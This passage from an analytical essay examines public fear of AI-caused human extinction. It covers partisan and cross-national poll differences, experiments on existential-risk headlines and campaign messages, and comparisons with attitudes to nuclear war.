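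The split is recent and still fairly small. In the six-country poll, The Blaze's figures imply that 61 percent of Trump's 2024 voters and 72 percent of voters on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That 11-point gap is far narrower than the 64-point gap on climate change. Trump's comment about a hoax came on the second of the poll's three days, so many respondents had probably not heard it. Elon Musk, whom many Republicans admire, had also sided with Amodei, so conservatives were hearing both alarming and reassuring messages from people they trusted.

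French voters were less divided by party than American voters, at least about policy. Support for a pause ranged from 48.4 percent among supporters of the far-right National Rally to 55.8 percent on the left. In the United States, 44 percent of Trump's voters and 58 percent of voters on the left wanted a pause. Zaller's model would predict this if French party leaders disagreed less than American ones, but nobody has compared what they said. Support for a pause also depends on whether people think falling behind would harm their country.

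The increase among liberals could have another cause. Many American liberals may have turned against AI because they dislike the executives who build it or those executives' links with Trump, and then expressed that dislike when a pollster mentioned the end of humanity. Asking about other dangers from technology would help test this. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal since 2023. Following the same people over several years would settle whether they did.

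### Experiments on how to describe the danger

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested directly whether alarming news changes people's beliefs in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, which were all about existential risk, all about present harms such as biased decisions, or all about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

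The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about a sixteenth of the scale's range, a modest but real effect for a few headlines. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, an effect that critics of extinction warnings had feared.

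Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. A respondent who calls AI dangerous in a general poll therefore probably has misinformation or lost jobs in mind.

This is good evidence that news content can change beliefs about AI. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the researchers focused on beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact rather than on worry. They also varied the story but not the speaker. Explaining a difference between countries would require knowing whether the same headlines affect Germans and Americans differently, or whether the two publics simply see different headlines.

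Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 American adults 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the messages they found most and least compelling out of four. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

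Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is a poor theme for public campaigns. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience. If people avoid reminders of death, the message could fail because it is frightening. Fiske found that people expected little from action against nuclear weapons, and a person who dreads extinction may likewise see no point in signing a petition. The test therefore doesn't measure how much fear each theme causes.

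Its method also measures only relative appeal, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages were persuasive. Most of the researchers worked for organisations that want to mobilise the public or advise campaigns, so they had reason to look for the most useful theme. They tested only Americans, 11 months before the warnings of September 2026. When they ran the test, they saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, a view that would be harder to defend now.

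Elite framing therefore has the best experimental support of the three explanations, but mostly as an explanation of why beliefs change. The opinions of American liberals and conservatives have diverged roughly as Zaller's model predicts. Yet Americans, whose leaders are divided, are not clearly more or less afraid of extinction than the French, so there is little basis for explaining a country's level of fear by what its leaders say.

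### How AI differs from nuclear war

Being near AI differs from living beside a missile base because AI is a useful product, while the missiles give residents no comparable benefit. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. In all nine countries of YouGov's 2025 survey, more people thought AI was having a positive effect on healthcare than a negative one. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since the French accepted it while considering it at least as risky as Americans did. Use of AI may likewise show only that people need it or find it convenient, not that they feel safe.

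AI companies warn the public about a technology they also sell. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned the public about it after 1945, but they weren't competing for customers. A warning from an AI company could sound more believable, because it seems to go against the company's interests, or less believable, because it advertises how powerful the product is. French people have had both reactions. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34.2 percent thought the warnings were marketing, a higher share than average. Someone who trusts almost nothing an AI company says may still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

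Experts also disagree about AI's harms far more than they disagreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. *Big bang, low bar* describes critics, including the editors of the journal *Nature*, who in 2023 wanted less discussion of extinction and more of AI's present risks. *Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because its harms may spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The public also sees many possible harms. When Britain's national statistics office asked adults about AI's possible negative effects (ONS, 2026), 81 percent mentioned difficulty telling whether information was fake, 77 percent the use of their data without consent and 63 percent cybercrime.

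Where the harm is uncertain, leaders and journalists have more influence over what people imagine. That should make framing and foreign sources more important for AI than for nuclear war, and may make opinions less stable. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that Americans in 1983 could relate to nuclear war because of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities, which helped campaigners. Their example, *The Day After*, supports this argument less than they suggest, since it did not make Americans expect nuclear war any sooner. But they are probably right that AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima.

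The weak results for proximity also don't show how people would react to a major AI disaster in their own country, because no country has had one yet. The breach in Australia exposed only some unpublished statistics. In Nira Data's 2026 survey, fear of attack was highest in countries that had experienced one, such as Ukraine and Georgia. If an AI system caused many deaths in one country, people there might likewise become far more afraid than people elsewhere, and that experience would be a better measure of proximity than data centres or chatbot use.
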